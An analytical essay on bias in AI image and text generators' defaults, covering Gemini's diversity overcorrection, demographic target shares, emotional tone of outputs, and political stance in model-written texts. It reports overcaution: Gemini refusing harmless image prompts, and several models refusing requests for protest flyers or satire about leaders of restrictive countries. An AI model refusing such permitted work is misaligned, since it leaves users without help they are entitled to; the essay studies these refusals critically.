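Google's chatbot Gemini began generating images of people at the start of February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that within three weeks, users were complaining about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) lists Elon Musk among the critics who called the company "woke". On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) notes that Meta's image generator also drew criticism for racially diverse pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

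Google published its explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, by Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible. He writes that Gemini has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably wants to see a range of people. But he says Google's tuning for such a range "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused harmless prompts.

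These faults need different fixes. A Black Viking results from adding variety to a historical group that had little. Raghavan gives "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a prompt that Gemini should follow, and refusing it would fail a user who had specified the person's race. He doesn't give refusal rates for different groups, which could have been measured by sending paired prompts, such as "a white veterinarian" and "a Black veterinarian", several hundred times each. He also doesn't say whether the tuning changed the model itself or added words to prompts, so the affair isn't clear evidence against prompt revision in particular.

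### Why "a CEO" and "a German soldier in 1943" need different treatment

Neither "a CEO" nor "a German soldier in 1943" contains a word for race or gender. OpenAI's description of its 2022 technique suggests that it checks only for such words, in which case it would vary race and gender for both prompts. In the first section's formula, the instruction replaces P(z|x), the probability of each reading given the prompt, with the same distribution for every prompt. This does little harm for "a CEO", because a CEO can be of any race or sex and many readings are plausible. But the German soldiers of 1943 were almost all white men, so the country and year put nearly all the probability on one reading, and most of the added variety is error.

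Checking the wording can also miss prompts that do leave open who the person is. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a group of rich people", the revised prompt described "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some diversity. For "rich people", the revised prompt didn't mention diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it. "A successful person" produced 20 young white men in business dress, although none of the 20 revised prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. The samples are small, but they suggest that the phrase "a group of" mattered more than whether the prompt left open who the people were.

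A better rule is to vary an attribute only if both the prompt and the known facts about its subject leave it open. The user's instructions take priority, even over historical accuracy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) adopts much the same rule for the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran one set of tests on open prompts such as "a doctor" and another on prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which it expected no variation. On the second set, DALL·E 3 drew the expected attributes 92% of the time and the new generator 97%. OpenAI expects the model to follow a user who specifies other attributes, even if the picture is historically inaccurate.

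"A pope" is a harder case. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had four language models rewrite prompts to make the people in the pictures more varied, and included some prompts as traps. The models handled "Viking" and "king of England" mostly correctly, though Mistral's made three of its four English kings female. For the pope, ChatGPT's revised prompt specified a woman. The image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, did not follow that and produced a Black pope, apparently because the prompt also mentioned "blending cultural influences". Peinl counts this as a wrong depiction.

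The rule clearly excludes the female pope, because the Catholic Church admits only men to the office, but it doesn't clearly exclude the Black one. Nearly every pope of recent centuries has come from Europe, but the Church doesn't limit the office by race, and "a pope" could be a future or fictional one. "The pope in 1943", by contrast, refers to one particular man. A system therefore has to apply the rule to each attribute separately, and for "a pope" it would keep sex fixed and treat race as at least partly open. The rule doesn't specify what share of the popes should be Black, and the same question arises for CEOs and doctors.

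### Equal shares, population shares and role shares

Conitzer and Leben answer this question in several ways for 100 pictures of American doctors. Equal shares for the five official racial groups in the US Census would make 20 of the doctors Black. Matching the US population would make about 14 of them Black, and matching the country's actual doctors would make 6 of them Black. The table adds two German examples based on Peinl's figures.

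| Target | Black doctors, United States | Women as professional firefighters, Germany | Women as doctors, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Shares found in the population | 14% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Shares found in the role | 6% | under 3% | slightly over 50% |

The choice of target hardly matters for German doctors, but for firefighters, equal shares would produce more than 16 times as many women as role shares. If a developer makes no correction, the output instead follows the distribution in the training images. Conitzer and Leben point out that Black doctors might then make up even less than 6% of the doctors shown.

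Equal shares come closest to a neutral default, since no group on the list gets more pictures than another. They also work when nobody knows the real proportions, which Peinl notes is common for narrow topics. Conitzer and Leben also mention the argument that overcorrecting could compensate for past unfairness. The main objection is that the result depends on how someone drew up the list. OpenAI's hidden instruction listed six descents as examples, including both "Caucasian" and "White" but not East Asian. If GPT-4 had treated these as the full list, a third of the people would have been white and none East Asian. Equal shares can also make a small group look large. When Peinl prompted ChatGPT with "a happy couple", it made half of the couples same-sex.

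Using population shares avoids this because each group appears as often as it does in society. Conitzer and Leben see these shares as representing the world as it ideally should be, with every group equally likely to hold every job. But the developer has to choose which population to use. Baum and Villasenor observe that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo need different people. OpenAI's 2022 weights, based on the whole world, would suit neither city. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it eventually wants defaults closer to each user's location. Local defaults would help with the street scenes but would still misinform a German user about who works in the fire service.

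Role shares give that user accurate information, just as barns do in a picture of American dairy farming. The objection is that they also reproduce the effects of past exclusion, so a group that discrimination kept out of a profession would stay rare in pictures of it. Peinl supports equal representation of men and women in well-paid jobs and leadership, but doesn't want women to appear as criminals more often than the statistics warrant (5.6% of inmates in German prisons are women). Each choice may be reasonable, but both use the target that shows women in a better light. If a country imprisons a minority at a high rate, role shares for criminals would show that minority in a worse light.

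All three targets have defenders, but Peinl remarks that the image-bias studies reviewed for the paper assume equal shares are desirable. Peinl calls this unquestioned assumption a flaw in the debate but does not resolve it.

OpenAI's 2025 evaluation has a similar problem. The company disclaims any single "correct" balance of gender or race, but one of its main measures is Shannon entropy, which is highest when all groups appear equally often. For two sexes, with p as the share of women,

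H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split between men and women scores 1, and 3% women scores about 0.19. OpenAI describes raising this score as progress towards a more representative model, so the company treats an accurate picture of German firefighters as a failure.

A higher score also doesn't mean a closer match to the world's population. For prompts about individuals, racial entropy rose from 0.13 with DALL·E 3 to 0.36 with the new generator. The share of people OpenAI's classifier labelled white fell from 90% to 67%, and the share labelled Black rose from 0% to 19%. But the share labelled East Asian fell from 7% to 2%, although China alone has about a sixth of the world's people.

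### Hidden corrections and current tools

A correction that users can't see may leave stereotypes in place or add to them. In spring 2024, the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch generated 8,700 pictures of German candidates for the European Parliament with DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The prompts were gender-neutral sentences such as "X gives a speech to a crowd", in English and German. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* shows that DALL·E 3's prompt revision rewrote a seven-word prompt about the politician Martin Häusling to put him at a dinner table with two women and two men, and gave each of the four a different ethnicity.

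The pictures still followed stereotypes. The female politicians were consistently young, white and thin, while the men were often in their fifties with large chins and beards. DALL·E 3 seemed to produce the most stereotypical pictures of the three, even though it was the one whose corrections AlgorithmWatch could document.

The headline also claims that the companies make the biases worse, but the test can't establish that, because AlgorithmWatch deliberately avoided counting people by age, gender or race and didn't compare pictures with and without the corrections. Urman and colleagues' controlled comparison is better evidence that hidden rewriting can strengthen stereotypes, though it concerned countries, not politicians. Even an open instruction can replace one stereotype with another. *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (Mind the Product, 2026) reports that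 in a test of only 22 ChatGPT images from April 2026, a request to avoid stereotypes turned most of the professionals into much the same short-haired woman.

OpenAI now publishes less about who appears in its pictures by default. Its *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) covers prohibited images, biological risks and watermarks, but includes no test of which people the model draws when the prompt doesn't describe them. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from later that year, doesn't include one either, though OpenAI may still run such tests privately. *ChatGPT image bias*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that one of OpenAI's programming interfaces still revises image prompts automatically and returns the new text, so programmers can check whether it adds a race or gender that the user left out.

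## Favourable or unfavourable: measuring the tone of default images and texts

Valence, or favourability, depends on lighting, facial expressions, setting and choice of words. Viewers can disagree about all of these, so valence is harder to measure than something countable, such as the number of cows on pasture in 100 pictures, on which two people will mostly agree. Valence also differs from stance, since a text can oppose a party's policies while describing its members warmly. Researchers score valence with emotion classifiers, general-purpose models acting as judges, or human raters.

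### Classifiers, model judges and human raters

An emotion classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Mehta and Buntain (2024), in *Generating Fearful Images*, trained theirs on EmoSet, a collection of 118,102 images. Each image has one of eight labels: four positive (amusement, awe, contentment and excitement) and four negative (anger, disgust, fear and sadness). Text classifiers can often assign several emotions to one passage. A simple way to turn either result into a valence score is

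valence = positive share − negative share

so a set of pictures that is 70% positive and 30% negative scores +0.4.

A model judge labels outputs without special training for the task. Mehta and Buntain tried three general image-and-text models, including OpenAI's CLIP, which picks the label whose wording best matches the picture. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most examples of an emotion and rarely applies the label wrongly. The best general model averaged 0.32 across the eight emotions, while the best classifier trained for the task averaged 0.73. Having a model describe each picture and then classifying the description did worse, at about 0.22. Newer judges may well do better, but a developer needs to compare any judge's labels with people's before relying on it.

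Human raters can judge tone using a definition that fits the subject. Elhosary (2025), in *Pixels of Prejudice*, analysed 1,200 DALL-E 3 pictures on seven news topics. Pictures counted as positive if they showed people as strong, hopeful or resilient, negative if they showed them as helpless or as victims, and neutral if they showed everyday life without strong emotion. Of the pictures, 55% were negative, 25% positive and 20% neutral. When coders rescored a tenth of the sample, their agreement was at least 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

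Those percentages don't describe DALL-E 3's defaults, because 230 of the 300 prompts were follow-ups that Elhosary wrote to counter or probe biases in earlier pictures. Topics such as terrorism and the Gaza war are also distressing in themselves. The four pictures for each prompt were nearly identical, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

Calling a picture "negative" can mean that its mood is grim or that it treats its subject unfavourably. A picture of a refugee as a victim has a grim mood, but it may make viewers more sympathetic to refugees. Emotion scores measure mood, which is only sometimes a good guide to how a picture treats its subject.

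### Excited prompts and fearful pictures

Mehta and Buntain mainly asked whether image models add negative emotion that users didn't request. They used DiffusionDB, a public collection of images people made with Stable Diffusion and the prompts they typed. They scored the images with their trained classifier and the prompts with a text classifier called DeMuX. As a check, they rescored the prompts with a classifier based on another language model, RoBERTa. The table shows totals from their figures, with surprise counted as positive.

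| | Prompts (DeMuX) | Prompts (RoBERTa) | Stable Diffusion pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| All negative emotions | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| All positive emotions | 81% | 61% | 45% |
| Valence | +0.61 | +0.21 | −0.09 |

Fear was the most common emotion in the pictures, while excitement or joy dominated the prompts. The pattern held when Mehta and Buntain gave 200 of the prompts to GPT-4o, with fear accounting for 38% of its pictures and 6% of the prompts. They checked 200 of their image classifier's labels by eye and accepted 86% of them, compared with 96% of EmoSet's own labels. Even with errors at that rate, fear would probably still be the most common emotion in the pictures.

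The size of the shift is much less certain. Valence falls by 0.70 between prompt and picture when measured with DeMuX, but by only 0.30 with RoBERTa. The image classifier also has no neutral label and must give every picture exactly one emotion, even a dull picture of an empty street. Mehta and Buntain acknowledge this problem and note that EmoSet labels a picture of a yawning cat as "anger".

Some of the fear may also come from the subject rather than the model. A request for an epic dragon sounds exciting, but a good picture of a dragon is frightening, whoever draws it. The study did not compare the model's pictures with human artists' illustrations of the same prompts, scored by the same classifier. That comparison could separate the model's contribution from the subject's.

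Maryland Today's *How Images Reflect AI's Dark 'Spiral'*, an article from the University of Maryland, where Buntain works, goes further than the paper in reporting that even joyful or excited prompts tend to produce pictures in which fear is the dominant emotion. The paper compares all the prompts with all the pictures and gives no separate breakdown for the joyful ones. Joy in a prompt went with slightly less fear in the picture (a correlation of −0.14). All the correlations between DeMuX's prompt scores and the picture scores were weak, none stronger than 0.2. Either the pictures follow the mood of the prompts only loosely, or the classifiers measure mood poorly.

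Buntain attributes the fear to an "unvirtuous cycle" in which frightening and hostile images get more attention on social media, developers train models on them, and the models' output adds to the supply. This is plausible, but the study didn't examine training data. The prompts were also ordinary user requests, many of which specify far more than a subject, so the result is weak evidence of what a model draws for a bare contested term.

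As a remedy, Buntain suggests a slider that lets users adjust the emotional tone. But a slider that made pictures more positive might also change who appears in them. In one of Elhosary's examples, DALL-E 3 first drew a poor family in a food line as dark-skinned people in tattered clothes. When Elhosary added the word "hopeful", it drew well-groomed, lighter-skinned people with blue eyes.

### Rewilding without people or carcasses

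Image models can also make a subject look better than it is, as DALL-E 3 did with its dairy pastures. Rewilding means restoring land by letting natural processes take over, often with the return of lost species, though people dispute the definition. For *Digital nature in the AI era*, Wartmann and Cary (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepAI in August 2025 for one image of what rewilding looks like in Scotland and then one for England. They analysed the eight resulting images.

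None of the eight images showed a person, building, fence or footpath. Five had flowers in the foreground, and large mammals grazed peacefully or gazed at the viewer. Nothing was dead, rotting or being eaten. Wartmann and Cary describe the dominant impression as "an ordered and harmonious bucolic scene". *Digital natures in the AI era*, their short summary published by the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery, calls it "sanitised". The word "tame" comes from *AI makes rewilding look tame* (2026), The Conversation's article about the study.

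Eight pictures are too few to establish a rate. If half of all such pictures contained people, the chance of getting eight landscapes without any would be 1 in 256, so people probably appear in fewer than half. But if a fifth contained people, the chance would still be about 17%. Wartmann and Cary read the pictures closely instead of scoring them, which suits their purpose but gives no valence score to compare with other studies.

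Their larger sample is 4,667 images from the websites and Instagram accounts of nine British rewilding organisations. These look much like the chatbots' images, with many beavers, ponies and red squirrels, hardly any reptiles, and few deer carcasses even though several of the organisations manage deer. They do include some people, mostly hikers, volunteers, schoolchildren and landowners. The University of Aberdeen press release *AI's wild take on rewilding* warns that the organisations are inadvertently training AI systems to reproduce this vision. The resemblance is consistent with that, but the study didn't trace the chatbots' training data, and both sets of images could instead reflect an older taste for picturesque scenery.

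One study found fearful pictures and the other idyllic ones, but the findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Mehta and Buntain compare the mood of pictures with the mood of their prompts, across whatever subjects users chose. Wartmann and Cary compare the content of pictures of rewilding with what rewilding involves. A model that draws menacing dragons and gentle meadows would produce both results. Mehta and Buntain's classifier labelled 18% of the Stable Diffusion pictures as awe or contentment, and the rewilding landscapes would probably fall into those categories. The two studies would conflict only if that classifier found mostly fear in a large set of rewilding pictures.

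The rewilding pictures also show why a higher valence score isn't necessarily better. A carcass or a rotting trunk would probably make a picture of rewilding more faithful but lower its score. The score also depends on the viewer. Wartmann and Cary cite research in which people accepted dead wood in forests more readily after learning its ecological importance, and some rewilding practitioners find it beautiful. An empty Highland glen may please a visitor, while someone who knows that its inhabitants were driven out may find it bleak. A valence score therefore needs a description of who gave it, or whose labels the classifier learned from.

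### Palestinians, terrorists, Democrats and Republicans

When the prompt names a group of people, an unfavourable default can insult that group. In November 2023, The Guardian reported that WhatsApp's AI sticker generator had produced children with guns for the prompt "Palestine". OECD's *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that the generator did not associate Israelis with guns in the same way. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, replied that its models, like all generative AI systems, could return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs, and that it would keep improving the feature.

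This reply doesn't explain the asymmetry, because random errors should affect both groups about equally. But the reports cover only a few stickers, so they are weak evidence of how often the generator produced such images.

In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) generated over 16,000 images on 160 topics with two open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, and had people label the apparent race, sex, age and build of those shown. They write that more than 90% of the "terrorist" pictures from both models looked Middle Eastern, but their tables give 98% for Stable Diffusion and only 67% for Flux-1, where the other 33% looked white. All the Flux-1 percentages for the other ideologies are multiples of five, which suggests that the labelled samples were small.

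The pattern is still credible because Elhosary also found it in DALL-E 3. The terrorists it drew almost always looked Arab or Middle Eastern. When asked for Western terrorists, it drew Western-looking people who seemed less threatening, and some still wore a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with the Arab world.

A valence score would catch the stickers, because "Palestinian" names a people and the gun makes the picture unfavourable. It could miss the stereotype of terrorists as Middle Eastern, because "terrorist" is already unfavourable and the picture may be equally grim whether the man looks Middle Eastern or white. The two results are also different conditional probabilities, the chance of a weapon given a Palestinian and the chance of Middle Eastern features given a terrorist. A model that draws nearly every terrorist as Middle Eastern might still draw nearly every Middle Eastern person at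 a desk or a market stall.

Elhosary's refugee pictures come closer to a proper paired test. For "Syrian refugee crisis", DALL-E 3 drew a shaggy man holding his child in a dusty place. For "Ukrainian refugee crisis", it drew a mother in a clean, orderly scene with little sign of suffering. The prompts differ only in nationality, but there is just one set of near-identical pictures for each, which is enough to illustrate a difference in tone but not to measure it.

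The evidence on American parties is weaker still. *OpenAI and political bias in Silicon Valley*, an opinion column by Leetaru, describes images that ChatGPT made with DALL-E in December 2023. They showed the Democratic Party as a diverse crowd in a busy city and the Republican Party as a quiet rural scene. Democratic voters were shown as a young Black woman and a Hispanic man, and Republican voters as a middle-aged white couple. Leetaru appears to have used one image per request and scored none of them. ChatGPT's explanations praised both sides, linking Democrats with progress and Republicans with tradition, so the images may be stereotyped without differing much in tone.

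Leetaru's requests for campaign images point more clearly to a slant, though they name a side and so don't test a default. A request to promote gun ownership produced a dystopian classroom with guards and an instructor whose finger was on the trigger. A request to criticize clean energy produced windmills rising out of pollution. The request to promote fossil fuels also produced what looked like an advertisement for the opposite, so a general difficulty with criticism wouldn't fully explain the results. A fair test would ask the model to promote and criticize each side many times, but Leetaru doesn't report a request to criticize fossil fuels.

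Porikli and Porikli counted traits in generated images of Democrats and Republicans, but the counts don't settle whether the images are unfavourable. In Stable Diffusion 1.5's images, 64% of the Democrats and all of the Republicans looked white. Flux-1 drew only white men for both parties, but it made every Republican elderly and overweight, while 10% of the Democrats were elderly and 40% were overweight. The real parties' voters differ in race and age, so some difference would be representative, but showing every Republican as old and overweight is a caricature.

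### Criticism of governments in text

For text, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Its researchers chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, they picked four leaders or institutions and wrote seven requests about each. They sent every request to each model five times and collected 13,524 responses.

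Two of the requests were for critical texts, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The refusal rate rose from 16% to 59% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0% to 30% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but hardly changed for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (23% and 24%), and xAI's Grok 4 Fast never refused. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once saying that it couldn't do this for any political leader, but it wrote all five against Donald Trump.

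Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reported the Board's result as a finding about Western leaders, although the permissive group includes Japan and Taiwan. The Board measured whether the models wrote criticism on request, so a harsh limerick and a gentle one both counted as compliance. The headline could wrongly suggest that the Board measured how critical the texts were. Because the prompts asked for criticism, the results don't show what tone a model takes when someone types only a leader's name.

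The gap is harder to explain by speech laws alone because Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests for criticism about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Models may be reacting to how politically sensitive a place seems.

Three other requests were yes-or-no questions about whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The models declined to choose in 41% of cases for each group of places. When they chose, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The Board counts both answers as favourable, so the models were more favourable to the permissive governments on support and to the restrictive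 ones on protest.

This coding probably overstates how favourable the protest answers are. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 for permissive places. A warning that protest is dangerous is not favourable to the government, so scoring the explanation would measure valence better than scoring the yes or no.

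Equal valence would be a poor target for descriptions of these governments. An accurate account of a state that jails its critics has to mention the arrests, and an account of Chile may contain nothing comparable. To make the two equally favourable, a model would have to leave out the arrests or exaggerate Chile's faults. But differences in the facts can also be used to excuse almost any slant, because someone has to choose which facts to include. Llama 4 Maverick's reasoning about whether to support the Chinese Communist Party covered both political repression and the growth that had lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. An answer with only one of these facts would still be true, but it would be much more favourable or much less.

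Equal treatment is a better target for refusals. A government's worse record is no reason to refuse to criticize it, and the Board sent its queries from Australia, where such criticism is legal. A model can warn the user about legal risk and still write a protest flyer. That risk is the best defence of the gap, because the flyer prompt describes a protest in the country itself, so the user may be there, and a Thai citizen who insults the king can go to prison.

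### One design for text and images

The same test can cover both media if it compares a model's output with reference material about the same subject. For paired terms a and b, let V be the average valence of the model's outputs and B the average valence of the reference material, both scored by the same method. The gap that the model adds is

G = [V(a) − B(a)] − [V(b) − B(b)]

Suppose the prompts are "a Party A rally" and "a Party B rally", and Party B's rallies more often end in arrests. The references are randomly chosen press photographs for the images and news agency reports for the texts. All the numbers are invented and use a scale from −1 to +1.

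| | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Model output, Party A | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| Model output, Party B | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Raw gap | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Reference material, Party A | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Reference material, Party B | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Gap after subtracting the baseline (G) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| G in standard deviations | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two thirds of the raw gap in the texts is also present in the news reports, and the model adds the remaining 0.10. In the images, the model adds 0.30, three times as much, but image scores in this example also vary three times as much as text scores. Relative to the usual spread in each medium, the model favours Party A equally in both.

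Subtracting the baseline also removes some of the scorer's errors. If a classifier rates every crowd as frightening, it lowers the scores of real photographs as well as generated images. The errors cancel only if they are the same for both, so human raters should check a sample of each.

The number of outputs matters as much as the scoring. With 200 independent images in each of the four sets (two of model output and two of reference photographs), the standard error of G is √(4 × 0.60² / 200), or about 0.085. A gap of 0.30 is then clearly more than chance. With four images in each set, the standard error is 0.60, twice the gap. A test with one picture per party, like Leetaru's, provides no way to estimate the error.

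Refusals need to be counted separately. If a model refuses a third of the requests about one party and none about the other, the first party's average leaves out that third. Pooling several models causes a similar problem, because the models that rarely refuse supply most of the scores. This is why Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast produced most of the difference on the question of support in the Board's study.

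The baseline is the most disputable part of the design. Press photographers look for conflict, so Party B could object that their pictures already make its rallies look worse than they are. If the researchers instead used photographs taken by each party's own supporters, both parties' baselines might be +0.50, and the gap in the images would return to 0.50. Publishing G for both sets of photographs would show readers how much of the measured slant depends on the baseline.

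## Political issues named without a side: what language models write

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) measured the stance, not the tone, of texts that six language models wrote about 107 political proposals, such as an aviation tax and the adoption of the euro. The models wrote these essays, speeches, tweets and other texts in the weeks before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 13, 2026.

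Of the 107 proposals, 97 came from three Swedish voting guides, which are online questionnaires that match users with parties. The researchers added ten of their own, then combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks and phrased every combination in three ways. The neutral form only names the proposal, while the other two also call it a good idea or a bad idea. This gave 24,717 prompts in Swedish, and each model received each prompt once.

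Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then labelled the texts. Label 1 ("only pro") means a text gives only the case for the proposal. Label 2 ("mostly pro") means it overwhelmingly favours the proposal but includes at least one caveat or opposing point. Label 3 covers texts that are descriptive, unclear or roughly balanced. Labels 4 ("mostly con") and 5 ("only con") are the equivalents of labels 2 and 1 for texts against the proposal. Refusals have a separate label.

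A model has a "clear tendency" on a proposal if at least 50% of its texts have the same label. When all 77 texts are available, that means at least 39 texts. The table shows the number of proposals on which the neutral prompts produced a clear tendency.

| Model | Only pro | Mostly pro | Neutral | Total, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest (OpenAI) | 2 | 5 | 77 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 27 | 0 | 43 | 70 |
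| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 50 | 0 | 9 | 59 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | 31 | 0 | 22 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 21 | 0 | 31 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 38 | 0 | 11 | 49 |

OpenAI's model was usually neutral, while DeepSeek's and xAI's more often argued only for the proposal. No model mostly opposed or mostly refused any proposal, and refusals made up 0.9% of all texts.

The 50% rule treats "only pro" and "mostly pro" as different labels. A model with 45% of its texts in each category would have no clear tendency, although 90% of its texts took the same side. DeepSeek's low total therefore doesn't mean its texts were balanced. The rule can also hide a lean, because a model with 39 neutral texts and 38 that argued only for the proposal would count as neutral.

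Bruinsma and colleagues also average the labels into a score from +2 ("only pro") to −2 ("only con"), leaving out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts labelled 1 ("only pro"), one labelled 2, 25 labelled 3, 17 labelled 4 and 20 labelled 5 ("only con"), and refused three times. Its score is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74 = −0.46, so its texts leaned against the proposal on average, even though no label reached 50%.

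### Arguing for whatever the prompt proposes

"Pro" in these results means agreement with a proposal as worded. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading it as left or right, because the proposals point in different political directions. The list includes both "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax", so a model that agreed with every proposal would score as pro on both.

The neutral prompts also encourage agreement. The study gives the example "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". Anyone given that assignment would argue for the euro, whatever they thought of it. Other tasks asked for a manifesto, a speech or five arguments, which usually take a side too. But when the prompt called a proposal a bad idea, 97% to 99% of each model's texts opposed it.

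Two of the proposals give a rough idea of how much the wording matters. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal the Gender Recognition Act, an existing reform. Someone with a consistent view of gender policy would probably support one and oppose the other. But the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second. If a and b are a model's scores on two opposite proposals, then

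pull of the wording = (a + b) / 2

lean on the issue = (a − b) / 2

For those five models, the pull is 0.81 and the lean is 0.02. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, which gives a similar pull (0.73) but a conservative lean (−1.19). The two proposals aren't exact opposites, and one pair can't represent 107 proposals. Still, these results suggest that much of the "pro" text came from the prompts and that Grok does differ from the other models. Grok was also more supportive than the others of deporting dual citizens (+1.55 against +0.68) and of banning burqas and niqabs in public (+1.36 against +0.54). Testing every proposal together with its reverse would separate the two effects properly.

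The voting guides also list the parties' answers, so Bruinsma and colleagues could measure the distance between each model and each party. The Social Democrats, the largest party, were numerically closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The measure also favours parties that answer mildly. It codes "agree" and "disagree" as +1 and −1, and "completely agree" and "completely disagree" as +2 and −2, so a model that scored 0 on every proposal would be closest to the party with the fewest "completely" answers, whatever that party's politics.

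### IssueBench and its neutral phrases

The writing tasks, the scale and the 50% rule come from *IssueBench*, by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026). They identified 212 political issues in 1.77 million opening prompts from chatbot users. They also turned users' writing requests into 3,916 templates by removing the subject and any sign of a side. For example, a request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about" followed by a blank for any issue, with the spelling mistake left in.

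The neutral form of an issue is a phrase such as "the legalization of marijuana", which is less of an instruction to argue than a full proposal would be. The scale seems reliable, since two people who labelled 500 texts disagreed on only 14. The best of 13 models tested as labellers confused "only" with "mostly" fairly often, but almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. The Swedish labels are less certain, because Bruinsma and colleagues used a different labelling model and hadn't finished checking a sample of 540 texts by hand.

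The *IssueBench* preprint (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight models from late 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a clear tendency on 180 of the 212 issues: it was neutral on 69, in favour on 67 and against on 44. Some of those 44 are things that almost everyone rejects, but only 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, so the model also opposed at least 19 others. Models do write against things by default when the prompt only names them, which is another reason to think the wording of the Swedish proposals kept opposition so low.

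Even short phrases can favour a side. The issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most consistently neutral include "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI". It most consistently favoured issues such as "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions". Röttger and colleagues point out that Americans are divided on carbon emissions too, so the model's support for cutting them isn't a consensus view. However, unlike "the ethics of abortion", "the reduction of carbon emissions" names a goal rather than a question, and an essay about a goal tends to explain why people pursue it.

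Röttger and colleagues compared the models with US voters who answered questions about 20 issues on the website iSideWith. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the issues, and more extreme than voters of either party on ten. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1, while the models scored about −0.5. A default like this is neither neutral nor representative of Democrats. However, the website's users are volunteers, and the 20 issues may not be typical of American politics.

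### Templated and synthetic prompts

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, August 2026) tested how far the way researchers build a prompt changes the stance they measure. It covers immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three international conflicts. The templated prompts, like those in IssueBench, insert a fixed phrase into a sentence adapted from a real request. For the synthetic prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote complete requests from detailed instructions and 20 real examples per topic. Each method produced 2,700 prompts, which asked for writing help, information or an opinion. Three people ranked a sample by how likely a real user was to have typed each prompt. They ranked the synthetic prompts as high as real ones and the templated prompts much lower.

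OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini answered both the templated and the synthetic prompts. Three other models scored the answers from −2 to +2, with one side of the dispute at each end. Answers to neutral templated prompts were on average 0.48 from the midpoint, compared with 0.07 for neutral synthetic prompts. For neutral requests for information about climate change, the score was −1.63 for templated prompts and −0.39 for synthetic ones, both towards urgent action.

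Chalkidis attributes most of the gap to the inserted phrases. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" implies that the problem is serious enough to need a response, and "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" implies that Russia is at fault. These two topics account for 85% of the difference between the methods under neutral prompts. The two methods mostly agreed on the other four topics. Grok 4.3, the other model in the study, gave similar results.

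The Swedish prompts insert whole proposals into templates, so they may have the same problem to a greater degree. The synthetic prompts may err in the other direction, because Chalkidis defines a neutral user as "even-handed". One prompt asks what fair solution both Israelis and Palestinians could accept. A balanced reply does what this user asked, but a user who types only "Israel and Palestine" hasn't asked for balance. The low figure of 0.07 therefore shows that the model can stay neutral when the request is even-handed, but it may be less neutral when the prompt is only a name.

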